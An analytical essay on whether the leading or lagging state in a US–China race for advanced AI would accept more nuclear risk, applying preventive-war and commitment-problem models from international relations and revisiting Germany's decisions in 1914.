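# Which Side of an AI Race Would Be More Willing to Risk Nuclear Escalation

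## The question and the terms it needs

Scholars of international relations have long studied preventive war. A state that expects a rival to grow much stronger may prefer to fight, or threaten to fight, while its own chances are still good. In 2025 and 2026, several writers on security policy applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to the United States and China. Some of them expect the first country with a sufficiently advanced AI to gain military and economic power that no other country could match. If governments come to expect the same, one of them might attack the other's AI programme before that happens, and the attack could end in nuclear war. The question is whether the government that is behind in AI or the one that is ahead would accept a greater risk of nuclear war.

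Either side of an AI race could have a reason to attack the other. Most people first guess that the side that is behind would be more willing to risk nuclear escalation, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues along these lines. As Delaney restates their case in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone builds an AI that surpasses people in every strategically important field, so they will stop such a project by force. But Karl Mueller of RAND, an American policy research organisation, argues that preventive attack could also appeal to a state that already has the technology and wants to keep its advantage. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

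In late 2026 the strongest AI models are American, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. But an expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* warned that a three-month gap can disappear quickly if the other side is better at putting AI to military use. Both countries have nuclear weapons, though China has fewer.

### Leader, laggard and declining state

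The leader is the state that governments believe has the more advanced AI at a given time, and the laggard is the state they believe is behind. In late 2026 the United States is the leader and China is the laggard. The terms refer only to AI, so China is the laggard despite its strength in missiles. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that these missiles already pose a serious problem for American forces in the Western Pacific.

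A declining state is one that expects to be weaker relative to its rival in the future than it is now. A laggard is in decline if it expects the gap in AI to become a gap in military power, and a leader is in decline if it expects the laggard to catch up. The United States was a leader in this position in the late 1940s, when it alone had the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union was working on one. The online essay *AI and the Probability of Conflict* compares this with the dilemma of a dominant power whose challenger is about to reach advanced AI first. According to the essay, the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured striking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, but American leaders held back because of the extreme consequences.

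A ranking of current AI models cannot show which government expects its position to decline. China's leaders might not expect theirs to. Mueller suggests that they could choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans develop the technology first because they expect China to make better use of it. Attacking American laboratories would then be counterproductive, and China would focus on espionage instead.

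### Preventive and preemptive attack

A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and preemptively when it believes the rival is about to attack. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq did not yet have a bomb. Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, while Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, is the usual textbook example of preemption, although historians dispute how imminent an Egyptian attack was.

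The difference matters legally because preemptive war may be lawful, while merely preventive war usually is not. Writers on AI often blur the two. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* calls a strike on a challenger close to a breakthrough "pre-emptive", though the challenger is not about to attack anyone. Mueller deliberately uses a broad definition of preventive attack that includes cyberattacks and sabotage as well as open war. This suits the subject because many of the acts a worried government might consider against an AI programme fall well short of war.

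### AGI and decisive strategic advantage

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. A single AGI could write software, plan a supply route and interpret satellite photographs, each as well as a trained person, whereas a chess program can only play chess. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) uses almost exactly this definition.

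Other definitions of AGI are more demanding. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to match the most competent humans, and keeps the word "superintelligence" for systems far beyond that. Mueller considers it crucial that AGI can improve itself and create new applications on its own. These choices affect the argument. If AGI merely does what people do, a rival might have years to catch up. But the first state with AGI that can improve itself could pull away quickly, which gives the others a reason to hurry. Mueller adds that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for peace than when it actually arrives or what it does.

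A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for a state to impose its will on all rivals and to keep doing so. A state would have it if, for example, it could destroy every rival's nuclear forces, shoot down whatever survived and prevent anyone from rebuilding. Being the only state with a powerful technology does not guarantee such a lead. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it could not make the Soviet Union leave Eastern Europe.

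Why would anyone expect AGI to do better? Mueller collects four capabilities that its advocates predict:

- offensive military and cyber power that other states cannot resist;
- defences that protect even against a large nuclear strike;
- economic growth fast enough to change the distribution of power;
- control of information good enough to reshape a rival's politics.

All four are hypothetical. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. Its owner would have to find valuable tasks that AGI performs more cheaply than the alternatives, and the effort to turn capability into power could fail. But expecting dominance can do harm even if the expectation is mistaken. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller,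 2026) sees a serious danger to American security in an all-out race, and traces such a race to the belief that whoever gets AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

### Secure second strike

A state has a secure second strike if it can retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing an attack. The standard example is a nuclear-armed submarine hidden at sea. An enemy might destroy every silo and bomber base on land and still lose its own cities the same day. As long as both states have this ability, neither can use a lead in AI to disarm or conquer the other without suffering intolerable losses.

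Scholars disagree about whether AI could take away a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that AI-based intelligence could make it much easier to find warheads, missiles and submarines. A first strike would then carry a lower risk of retaliation, and nuclear powers that feared such a strike would keep their forces closer to hair-trigger alert and react to more ambiguous signs of attack. Fearon doubts that AGI could give an attacker high confidence of success against well-managed forces, because the defender can move launchers, use decoys and cut its weapons off from outside networks, and the attacker cannot rehearse the real operation. Even a near-perfect missile shield would not rule out retaliation, since missiles are not the only way to deliver a nuclear weapon.

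Fearon currently has the stronger technical argument, because an attacker would have to find nearly all of a defender's nuclear weapons to prevent retaliation by the few that survive. But his argument is about what an attacker could safely do, and a frightened defender may reason differently. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified worry about a first strike might make states quick to launch in a crisis. A government that doubts it could retaliate after a first strike also has more reason to stop a rival's AI programme early.

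### What a state might do

The possible acts range from covert interference to open war. A state could sabotage a rival's computer systems to spoil or delay its work, or hit its data centres, chip factories or power supplies with conventional weapons. It could also make threats without carrying them out. Mueller stresses that the response depends on how destructive and outrageous the attack is and on how easily the victim can tell who did it. Sabotage might pass for a technical fault, but no state could bomb American data centres anonymously.

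Taiwan is a special case because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. Pressure on Taiwan could threaten the chip supply without any attack on American or Chinese territory. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait would become a war. In such a war, the motive for attacking an AI industry can be hard to identify. Mueller observes that the United States and China might go to war over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, then attack each other's AI industries to gain leverage or do economic damage.

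### Three decisions that are easy to confuse

People who argue about an AI race often treat three decisions as one: to attack a rival's AI programme, to accept a risk that the attack leads to nuclear war, and to use nuclear weapons.

Mueller considers it certain that some attacks are too limited, subtle or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response. But the threshold for a nuclear response is uncertain in advance, and the victim may be no surer of it than the attacker. A state can also accept a nuclear risk without intending to use nuclear weapons. In October 1962, President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade on Cuba to force the removal of Soviet missiles, knowing that the confrontation might end in nuclear war.

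Rendall and colleagues rely on this distinction. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, such as training an AI model. But they think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

The government that ends up using nuclear weapons may be the one that was originally attacked. Fearon writes that a nuclear power coerced over something important enough can respond by raising the risk of nuclear war or by using nuclear weapons in a limited way. The risk an attacker takes therefore depends partly on how the victim chooses to respond.

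Two ways of attacking the same facility can carry very different risks of nuclear use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sabotage has a 30 per cent chance of discovery, that discovery leads to fighting one time in ten, and that fighting leads to nuclear use one time in twenty. The chance of nuclear use is then 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.15 per cent. A missile strike is certain to be noticed. If it leads to fighting half the time, and fighting again leads to nuclear use one time in twenty, the chance is 0.50 × 0.05, or 2.5 per cent, nearly seventeen times as high. A government could therefore order the sabotage but refuse the strike, even if it wanted the facility gone just as badly in both cases.

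News coverage can blur these distinctions. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented the CNAS study as a call to consider attacks on Chinese data centres. The study's summary recommends a scenario exercise in which American officials would work out when and how they might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Such an exercise comes before any decision to attack, and further still before a decision about nuclear risk, but the recommendation does show that analysts in the leading state are thinking about force.

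### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

An AI monopoly is a period in which only one state has strategically decisive AI. A laggard may attack to prevent the leader from gaining a monopoly. For instance, China might sabotage an American project that it believed was months from AGI. A leader may also attack to preserve a monopoly it already has, as the United States might if it had AGI and saw that a Chinese laboratory was about to develop it too. In both cases, the attacker fears becoming weaker and cannot rely on its rival's promise not to exploit its new strength.

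CNAS divides the race into four phases, which help to show when each of the two situations could arise. In the first, both states are pursuing AGI; in the second, one is on the cusp of it; in the third, only one has it; and in the fourth, both do. The motive to prevent a monopoly should be strongest when a rival is on the cusp, and the motive to preserve one can exist only while a single state has AGI. CNAS warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. A government might then believe it was preventing a monopoly when its rival already had one.

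Some cases fall in between. If China made a sudden breakthrough and came within reach of AGI first, the United States might attack either as a leader trying to hold its place or as a new laggard trying to prevent a Chinese monopoly. The weapons and targets would be the same in either case, and the motive would depend on how Washington read the evidence at the time.

Burdette and Demelash used three scenarios to compare a state trying to preserve an AGI monopoly with a state trying to prevent one. They judged war to be unlikely in both situations, but more likely in the first. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, gives the same ranking for preventive attacks in general. This ranking contradicts the usual guess that the state behind is more dangerous, but it rests on reasoning about scenarios because no state has yet held an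 AGI monopoly.

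## Why an expected loss of power can make war look better now than later

In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), the political scientist Jack Levy used the term "preventive motivation" for a declining state's reason to fight early. Leaders who see a rival rising may fear having to fight later on worse terms, or facing years of growing demands that they will be too weak to refuse.

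The preventive motive does not always lead to war. Levy wrote in *Preventive War* (2011) that he could think of no war that this motive was enough to cause by itself. Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons. Levy therefore treats the motive as one cause among several and asks what makes it stronger or weaker.

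### What strengthens the motive

A larger expected decline gives a state more reason to fight, because the rival will later be able to win by a wider margin and demand more. This incentive also depends on leaders expecting the decline to last. In the mid-1930s, British leaders thought Germany's growing advantage would be temporary, and Levy considers this the critical reason they chose appeasement.

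Even a limited power shift can make war look better now than later if it takes the rival across an important threshold. The clearest case is a first nuclear weapon, but Levy also lists railways, arms purchases and technological breakthroughs. In 1904, for example, Japan went to war with Russia partly because the railway across Siberia would soon let Russia move far more troops to East Asia. AGI would be such a threshold if governments believed it brought a decisive strategic advantage. A laggard might then fear the leader's last few months of progress before AGI more than all its earlier progress.

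Leaders also have more reason to attack if they think the rival will use its new strength to make war or extract concessions, and a long rivalry or territorial dispute encourages them to think so. The United States and China have a long rivalry and are at odds over Taiwan. Levy, following the political scientist Dale Copeland, also expects the motive to attack to be stronger when two powers are far stronger than the rest, partly because the declining state cannot find allies strong enough to protect it later.

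A state that expects to lose power has less reason to attack early if it has other ways to stay safe. When Egypt bought a large quantity of arms from Czechoslovakia in 1955, Israeli leaders already believed that another war was inevitable, and they had failed to get arms of their own from France or the United States, which made an early attack more attractive. A country that is behind in AI but expects to catch up by copying the leader has less reason to attack early than Israel had.

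A declining state also needs a good chance of winning now with losses it can bear, which is why weak states seldom start preventive wars. A state that is still overwhelmingly stronger than its rival has little to fear yet. For a limited strike, Levy also considers how the rival would respond and how soon it could rebuild. A strike that gains only a few years may not be worth the risk. This counts against bombing data centres, since the victim could keep copies of its AI models elsewhere and build new facilities.

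### Leaders' attitude to risk

Leaders may accept worse odds when they think they are losing. Levy draws on experiments in which people chose between a certain result and a gamble. Most people took a certain gain even when the gamble was worth 20 to 30 per cent more on average. But when they faced a certain loss, they tended to gamble, even though the gamble was worse on average. For instance, someone might choose an even chance of losing $250 or nothing over a certain loss of $100.

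If leaders behave this way, a government that regards its decline as certain might choose a war with poor prospects. Levy's example is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. He also infers that a rising state should be cautious, because it can get what it wants by waiting. But the experiments are weak evidence about what a cabinet would do in a nuclear crisis, because they tested individuals, and the losses at stake were trivial compared with those of a nuclear war.

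Politicians may be more careful than this reasoning suggests. The nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie thought they rarely risk everything now for a speculative benefit far in the future. Leaders who start a war face the political consequences themselves, but if they wait, a successor may have to deal with the decline instead. Levy thinks elections may make democratic leaders especially inclined to wait.

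Both sides can have a preventive motive at the same time. Levy suggests that in 1941 Japan may have wanted to secure its dominance in East Asia before the chance disappeared, while the United States wanted to stop Japanese expansion from eroding America's position in the world. In an AI race, the American and Chinese governments could likewise each see their own country as the declining state.

This all depends on what leaders expect. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because they have no concrete evidence of it and no experience dealing with it. If so, they have little reason to attack a rival's AI programme, but one striking demonstration could change their minds.

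### Why the two states cannot simply make a deal

Even a strong fear of decline does not fully explain a war. War destroys lives and wealth, so both states could do better by agreeing on a settlement that reflects their strength. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose lives and wealth worth 10 in the fighting. Each can expect 40 from war and 50 from an equal split.

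Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational governments might fail to reach a peaceful settlement. They may have secret information about their strength or determination, and a reason to bluff about it. He showed that war can also break out when neither side has secrets, because of a commitment problem. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but no higher authority can enforce the promise, and once the state is stronger it will have good reason to ask for more. The declining state knows this and may attack before power shifts.

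In Fearon's argument, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a later attack. In his example, Russian leaders before 1914 might have wanted to promise Austria-Hungary that they would not push too hard in the Balkans, in order to avoid a preventive attack. But once the Russian army was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive policy, and Russia would have been drawn into pursuing one whatever its original intentions.

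The same reasoning would apply to a Chinese government that expected AGI to let the United States demand much more than it can today, even if that government did not think American leaders were unusually aggressive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" its adversaries if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. According to the paper, adversaries would be hard to convince if they were very confident that the United States would gain this advantage and want to use it against them, and easier to reassure if they had serious doubts.

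### The declining state's choice, step by step

Fearon turned the argument into a mathematical model. The version here follows Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, who wrote the model in terms of the declining state's chances. Two states divide some benefit, such as the income from a territory, in every period of an endless future. The value of the whole stream of benefits is 1. Four quantities determine what the declining state does:

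- p is its chance of winning a war now;
- p′ is its chance of winning a war in the next period, after the power shift;
- c is what a war would cost it, as a share of the value of the whole stream;
- δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that it gives to the next period compared with the present one.

The winner of a war takes all the benefits from then on. A declining state that fights now can therefore expect p − c.

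If it waits, the rising state can try to buy peace by handing over the whole of today's benefit. Today's benefit makes up 1 − δ of the total, which is one tenth if δ is 0.9. From tomorrow, the rising state will offer only just enough to prevent a war. This amount is p′ − c, the value to the declining state of fighting later, or nothing at all if fighting later would not pay. Waiting is thus worth at most (1 − δ) + δ·max(0, p′ − c), where "max" means the larger of the two numbers in the brackets. The declining state fights if

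p − c > (1 − δ) + δ·max(0, p′ − c)

In an invented case, the declining state's chance of winning drops from 0.5 to 0.1 in one period, war reduces its payoff by 0.1, and δ is 0.9. Fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Fighting later would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so the rising state will not need to offer anything after today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 0.1, less than fighting now, so the declining state attacks.

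If the rising state would also lose 0.1 by going to war, it too can expect only 0.4 from fighting now. A permanent division that gave 0.45 to the declining state and 0.55 to the rising one would leave both better off than war. But the rising state would break the agreement in the next period, when the declining state could no longer defend it.

The declining state in the example would still attack if the rising state made the most generous offer it could credibly promise, which is to keep only what it could get by fighting. That is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for the declining state in every later period. Waiting is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, still less than the 0.4 from fighting now. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, allowed for this generosity and derived a more general condition. He concluded that bargaining breaks down when the power shift in a single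 period is larger than the amount the two states would save by avoiding war.

The rising state can sometimes avoid this problem by limiting its own gains. Fearon notes that a European power that gained territory was traditionally expected to let others make compensating gains, which reduced their incentive to attack it. In Liu and Wen's model, a rising state keeps trade barriers in place because a smaller market is less worth fighting over. A state about to reach AGI might similarly share the benefits or slow down. But sharing the technology itself would strengthen the rival, and Powell shows that concessions that change the balance of power can themselves create a commitment problem. States can trade land peacefully if each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, but a concession that changes those odds abruptly, such as giving up a strategic mountain pass, can lead to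 war.

### Why speed matters more than final size

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning still drops from 0.5 to 0.1, but in eight steps of 0.05. At the first step, fighting is worth 0.4, as before. If the state waits one period, it can still fight with a 0.45 chance of winning, which is worth 0.35. Waiting is therefore worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.415, and the state does not attack.

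Rearranging the inequality gives the same result. As long as p′ is at least as large as c, the declining state fights only if p − δp′ exceeds (1 − δ)(1 + c), which is 0.11 here. At the first step, p − δp′ is 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.095. This difference falls with every later step and reaches 0.06 at the last, so the state never fights, even though it ends up as weak as in the sudden case.

The table compares several invented cases. War costs the declining state 0.1 in all of them.

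| Change in the chance of winning | δ | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.10 at once | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Fights |
| 0.50 to 0.40 at once | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 | Fights |
| 0.50 to 0.45, first of eight steps | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.415 | Waits |
| 0.15 to 0.10, last of eight steps | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Waits |
| 0.50 to 0.45, first of eight steps | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.3825 | Fights |

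A sudden 0.1 loss of power leads to war, while a gradual 0.4 loss does not, because the rising state can hand over only one period's benefits at a time. That is enough to make up for a small loss of power within one period, but not a large one.

For AI, this means that how fast the technology advances could matter more than how powerful it eventually becomes. If AI gave the United States complete military superiority over thirty years, Washington could offer China something at each stage to make waiting worthwhile. A much smaller advantage that arrived within months might leave no time for such offers. AGI that could improve itself would be especially dangerous because it could advance that quickly. Levy adds that leaders who are unsure how far a rival will rise tend to treat a rapid rise as a sign that it will go far, and that a rapid rise gives them less time to find allies or build up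 their own strength.

Slow shifts in power can also lead to war. In the last row of the table, leaders give slightly more weight to the future, and the first small step is enough to make them fight. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2015) analysed shifts that last for many periods and found that slow but persistent ones can cause war, sometimes only after a delay. A gradual AI race could therefore stay peaceful for years and still end in an attack.

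Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when governments misjudge each other's abilities and intentions, and that fast progress might be safer if rivals can observe it. Such progress could well reduce wars that begin with a mistake, but it would not solve the commitment problem, since the states in Fearon's model agree completely about who is getting stronger and fight partly for that reason. In the same collection, Miles Brundage considers speed dangerous for other reasons. He argues that competitors in a hurry neglect safety and that rapid change makes international crises likely.

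### When war costs more than victory is worth

If c is larger than p, fighting now is worth less than zero. Waiting is never worth less than zero in this model, even if the rising state concedes nothing and later takes everything. Deliberately starting a war is therefore worse than waiting, however large or sudden the power shift. In the example of the sudden fall, a war cost of 0.4 would already be enough to prevent war.

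An all-out nuclear war would cost far more than that. If it cost three times the value of everything in dispute, even certain victory would leave the winner with 1 − 3 = −2. As long as both states have a secure second strike, a government that compares these outcomes should prefer decline to a war it expects to become an all-out nuclear exchange.

This conclusion depends on how leaders value what they might lose, because c measures the harm from war relative to the value of the stake. A government would assign a much lower c if it thought foreign domination was almost as bad as nuclear destruction, or if it believed it could destroy the rival's nuclear forces before they were used.

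The simple model leaves out some costs of peace. Powell points out that a state may have to spend heavily on its armed forces, year after year, to deter its rival. If this burden is greater than the losses it expects from a war that would remove the threat, the state may prefer to attack. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that his government might have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. But the Soviet Union did not yet have a large nuclear force. Even decades of military spending would do far less harm than a war with a rival that could destroy American cities in return.

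But governments seldom have to choose between peace and certain nuclear war. A state could sabotage a rival's AI programme or blockade its chip supply, and hope that the confrontation stays limited. If such an act carried a 2 per cent chance of the nuclear war with a loss of 3, the expected loss would be 0.02 × 3 = 0.06, which is less than the loss from war in the earlier examples. A government that would never choose nuclear war might accept this risk to prevent a sudden loss of power. The highest chance of nuclear war it would accept is called its critical risk.

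German leaders had a preventive motive in the July crisis of 1914. They feared the growth of the Russian army, and they backed Austria's demands on Serbia despite a serious risk that Russia would fight. Fearon thinks they hoped at first that Russia would give way. He concludes that fear of Russia's rise made them much more willing to risk war but did not cause the war on its own. Levy, drawing on the historian Fritz Fischer, writes that German leaders wanted the war and waited for Russia to mobilise first so that Russia would get the blame. Fearon's reading is the more useful comparison for two nuclear powers, because they could end up in a war that neither would deliberately choose.

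## Which declining states start wars

Around 1900 the United States was outgrowing Britain, and by 1914 Russia was outgrowing Germany, but only Germany went to war with its rising rival. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Copeland tried to explain why some declining great powers attack and others do not. He defines a major war as an all-out war among the great powers that some of them might not survive as independent states. He calls his explanation dynamic differentials theory because it is based on both the gaps in strength between great powers and the direction in which those gaps are changing.

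Copeland argues that the state most likely to start a major war is a dominant military power that has begun to decline. Even leaders who want only security may start one, because they cannot know what a rival will want once it is stronger than they are. Levy's conditions, such as a large expected decline and a good chance of winning now, apply to any pair of states. Copeland also explains which states are strong enough to act on their fear of decline.

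### Military, economic and potential power

Copeland separates three kinds of power. Military power is the force a state can use now, and economic power is the output that pays for it. Potential power is anything a state could later turn into economic strength, such as population, land, raw materials and technical knowledge.

Copeland expects a state to be most likely to start a war when it has the best army but a smaller economy and population than its rival. Such a state cannot keep its military lead for long by spending more on weapons, because the rival can eventually outspend it. Its leaders will expect a deep decline that no reform, arms programme or alliance will stop.

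Other declines are shallower or temporary. A rival that rearms first may be ahead for a few years, until the other side's new weapons arrive. Copeland calls these swings power oscillations. A state with a stronger economy and a larger population can usually wait for the balance to swing back, whereas a state that is weaker in both may see its present advantage as its last.

### Why the number of great powers matters

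When there are several great powers, an attacker may have to fight a coalition. Even if it defeats one rival, the powers that stayed out will be fresh while its own forces are exhausted. Copeland therefore thinks that only a state with a significant military lead over every other can reasonably risk starting a major war. A declining state without such a lead is better off looking for allies.

When there are only two great powers, the attacker has one opponent to beat, and no third state is strong enough to change the outcome or gain from the damage. A state may therefore attack when it is only equal to its rival, or sometimes when it is weaker. Copeland's examples are the wars between Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs, all of which began when the two sides were roughly equal.

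This would explain why Britain did not fight the United States in 1900. Britain had a great navy but a small army, and Germany, France and Russia would all have gained from an Anglo-American war. Japan in 1941 fits the theory less well, because it attacked a much stronger country in a world of several great powers. According to Responsible Statecraft's account of Copeland's later work, a state may turn to hard-line policies because it fears losing access to vital markets and resources, as Japan did when the United States cut off its oil. So a desperate state may attack without the superiority that the original theory requires.

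### Harder policies and unintended war

Copeland also describes how a declining state can cause a war without choosing one. Its leaders can make concessions, build up their forces, try to contain the rival, force a crisis or attack. The tougher policies do more to slow the decline, but they also make it more likely that the two sides will slide into a war neither wants. Leaders therefore have to weigh the risk of further decline against the risk of such a war.

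Suppose, with invented numbers, that a declining state which shows restraint faces a 1 per cent chance of unintended war and a 10 per cent chance of ruinous defeat after its rival has grown, for a total of 11 per cent. Forcing a crisis raises the chance of unintended war to 6 per cent and lowers the chance of later defeat to 7 per cent, for a total of 13 per cent, so the government holds back. Now suppose the government expects a deeper decline, so that the chance of later defeat is 30 per cent with restraint and 15 per cent after a crisis. The totals become 31 and 21 per cent, and a government that cares only about its security will force the crisis.

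Copeland finds this pattern in the main crises of the early Cold War, including the Cuban missile crisis, which he attributes to the state that foresaw its own decline. But very few wars have broken out without leaders' authorisation (CNAS 2024). During the Cuban crisis, for example, American officials chose not to retaliate after Soviet troops shot down a spy plane. This is a good reason to doubt that a stray incident would start a war by itself, but it is less reassuring about a government that begins a crisis hoping for a concession and then decides to fight when its rival refuses.

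Rendall and colleagues suggest that using AI to automate nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Automation would make retaliation more certain if an attack killed the country's leaders, but it would add a risk of launching by mistake.

### Germany in 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne. Germany encouraged Austria to punish Serbia, Russia supported Serbia, and by early August all the great powers of Europe except Italy were at war. Copeland regards the war as a clear case of a dominant state, Germany, attacking because it expected to decline. Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues debated his account and its rivals in *New Light on 1914?* (2017).

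The power figures fit Copeland's theory fairly well. According to research he cites, Germany's usable military strength in 1914 almost matched that of Britain, France and Russia combined. But Russia had three times Germany's population and forty times its land, and French loans were paying for railways that would speed up a Russian attack. Russia was due to complete its military programme in about 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, said in 1914 that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, but he did not know how he would cope in two or three years.

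Copeland stresses that Germany behaved very differently a year and a half earlier. In the winter of 1912–13, Austria and Russia had both mobilised forces on their common border because of a war in the Balkans, and Berlin told Vienna to hold back. *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) recounts that the Kaiser and his senior commanders met in December 1912 and decided to postpone any general conflict until the summer of 1914, when Germany would have enlarged its army and widened the Kiel Canal for its biggest warships. In February 1913, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg wrote to the Austrian foreign minister that using force would be a grave error while there was some prospect of settling the conflict later on much better terms. In Copeland's view, Germany waited until its strength had peaked and then stopped restraining Austria.

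Copeland's other main piece of evidence is the German declaration of war on Russia on 1 August 1914. German troops were not due to fight Russia for weeks, so the declaration had no military purpose, and Bethmann kept it secret from all his commanders except Moltke. Copeland concludes that Bethmann wanted to stop Austria and Russia from reaching a settlement. Later that day Moltke heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and remarked that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well. Copeland takes this as proof that Moltke feared peace, but Moltke may simply have been exasperated, because the Kaiser had just ordered him to halt the advance in the west.

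#### Did Germany want the war or only risk it?

Copeland and the historian Marc Trachtenberg disagree about what German leaders preferred in early July. In Copeland's ranking, their first choice was a continental war with Austria on their side, ahead of a local war against Serbia, a negotiated peace and the existing situation. In the ranking he attributes to Trachtenberg, the continental war with Austria comes fourth, behind the other three. Both rankings put a continental war without allies last. If Trachtenberg is right, Germany was gambling on an easy victory and would have preferred peace to the war it got.

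The early evidence favours Trachtenberg. A diary entry about a meeting of German leaders on 5 July records a general view that Russia would stay out if Austria moved quickly, and most historians accept that German leaders then thought a local war was possible. Jarausch (2012), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, an article first published in 1969, calls their policy a "calculated risk". In his account, Bethmann supported a local war, and accepted the danger of a continental one, to break up the partnership between Russia, France and Britain.

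In reply, Copeland cites the diary of Bethmann's assistant, Kurt Riezler. On 8 July Bethmann told Riezler that Germany had a prospect of winning if war came from the east, and that if war did not come, Germany would "still" have a chance to divide its opponents. Copeland argues that "still" shows that a local war, with Russia staying out, was only the second-best result. One word is weak evidence for this, especially in a diary that Jarausch describes as a record of moods and conversations, not a systematic statement of fact.

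Historians disagree less about whether fear of decline influenced German policy. Bethmann said in 1918 that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", because the generals had told him that Germany could fight then without being defeated, but not two years later. Trachtenberg considers the influence of such thinking undeniable, but Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte deny it. Otte argues that Bethmann wanted only to keep the war between Austria and Serbia local.

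#### Was Germany dominant, and was its decline inevitable?

German leaders did not feel dominant. In May 1914 Moltke told his Austrian counterpart that Germany had no superiority over the French, and some studies by his staff had concluded that Germany could not surround and destroy the French army as its war plan required. The figures Copeland cites measure the strength Germany later showed in the war, but leaders in July 1914 could act only on what they believed, and Moltke's beliefs fit a desperate gamble better than a confident attack by the strongest power.

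Germany's decline was not clearly inevitable either. The historian Niall Ferguson points out that Germany was spending only 3.5 per cent of its national income on its armed forces and could have afforded more. He blames domestic politics and institutions for the shortfall. Copeland replies, in effect, that no budget could have changed Russia's size. Both may be right, since higher spending might have kept Germany safe for another decade but probably not for another fifty years. German leaders' belief that they could not keep up was what mattered in 1914.

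Stephen Schuker, who otherwise largely agrees with Copeland, objects that Germany had no intelligence showing that Russia would become hostile once it had rearmed. Jervis finds the German fear reasonable anyway. In Copeland's theory, uncertainty about the rival's intentions is enough. The theory is therefore widely applicable but hard to refute, because no government can be sure what another will want in twenty years.

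#### Were Germany's rivals thinking the same way?

Trachtenberg found French officials who also thought war now was better than war later. General de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, wrote on 30 July that France would never have a better strategic opportunity. On 6 August President Poincaré feared that Germany might accept American mediation, because a peace without victory would leave Germany as powerful as before.

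Copeland thinks these remarks came too late to count as evidence of a preventive motive. By the end of July, French leaders believed Germany would fight whatever they did, and they wanted to face it with Russia beside them. A preventive motive in his sense requires leaders to prefer war to a peace they could still have. With Russia growing stronger every year, France and Russia had good reason to want peace until at least 1917. His argument fits Russia well but France less well, because some French generals had spoken in favour of an early war in 1912 and 1913.

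Other scholars look elsewhere for the main cause of the First World War. Van Evera (1984) emphasises a widespread belief that the attacker would win, which made striking early attractive to rising and declining states alike. The Common Reader's *Causes At War* reviews a history by Sean McMeekin that puts much of the blame on Russia, and Williamson (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, argues that the old view that Germany was fully responsible is losing support. John Vasquez, in *Was the first world war a preventive war?* (2014), would call the war preventive only if fear of decline was its primary cause and any other causes were clearly secondary.

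By that standard the case is unproven. The evidence does show that leaders who expected their state to decline encouraged an ally to take a step they had forbidden the year before, even though they knew it could lead to a general war. Since the question here is who would risk escalation, it matters little whether they wanted the war or gambled on avoiding it.

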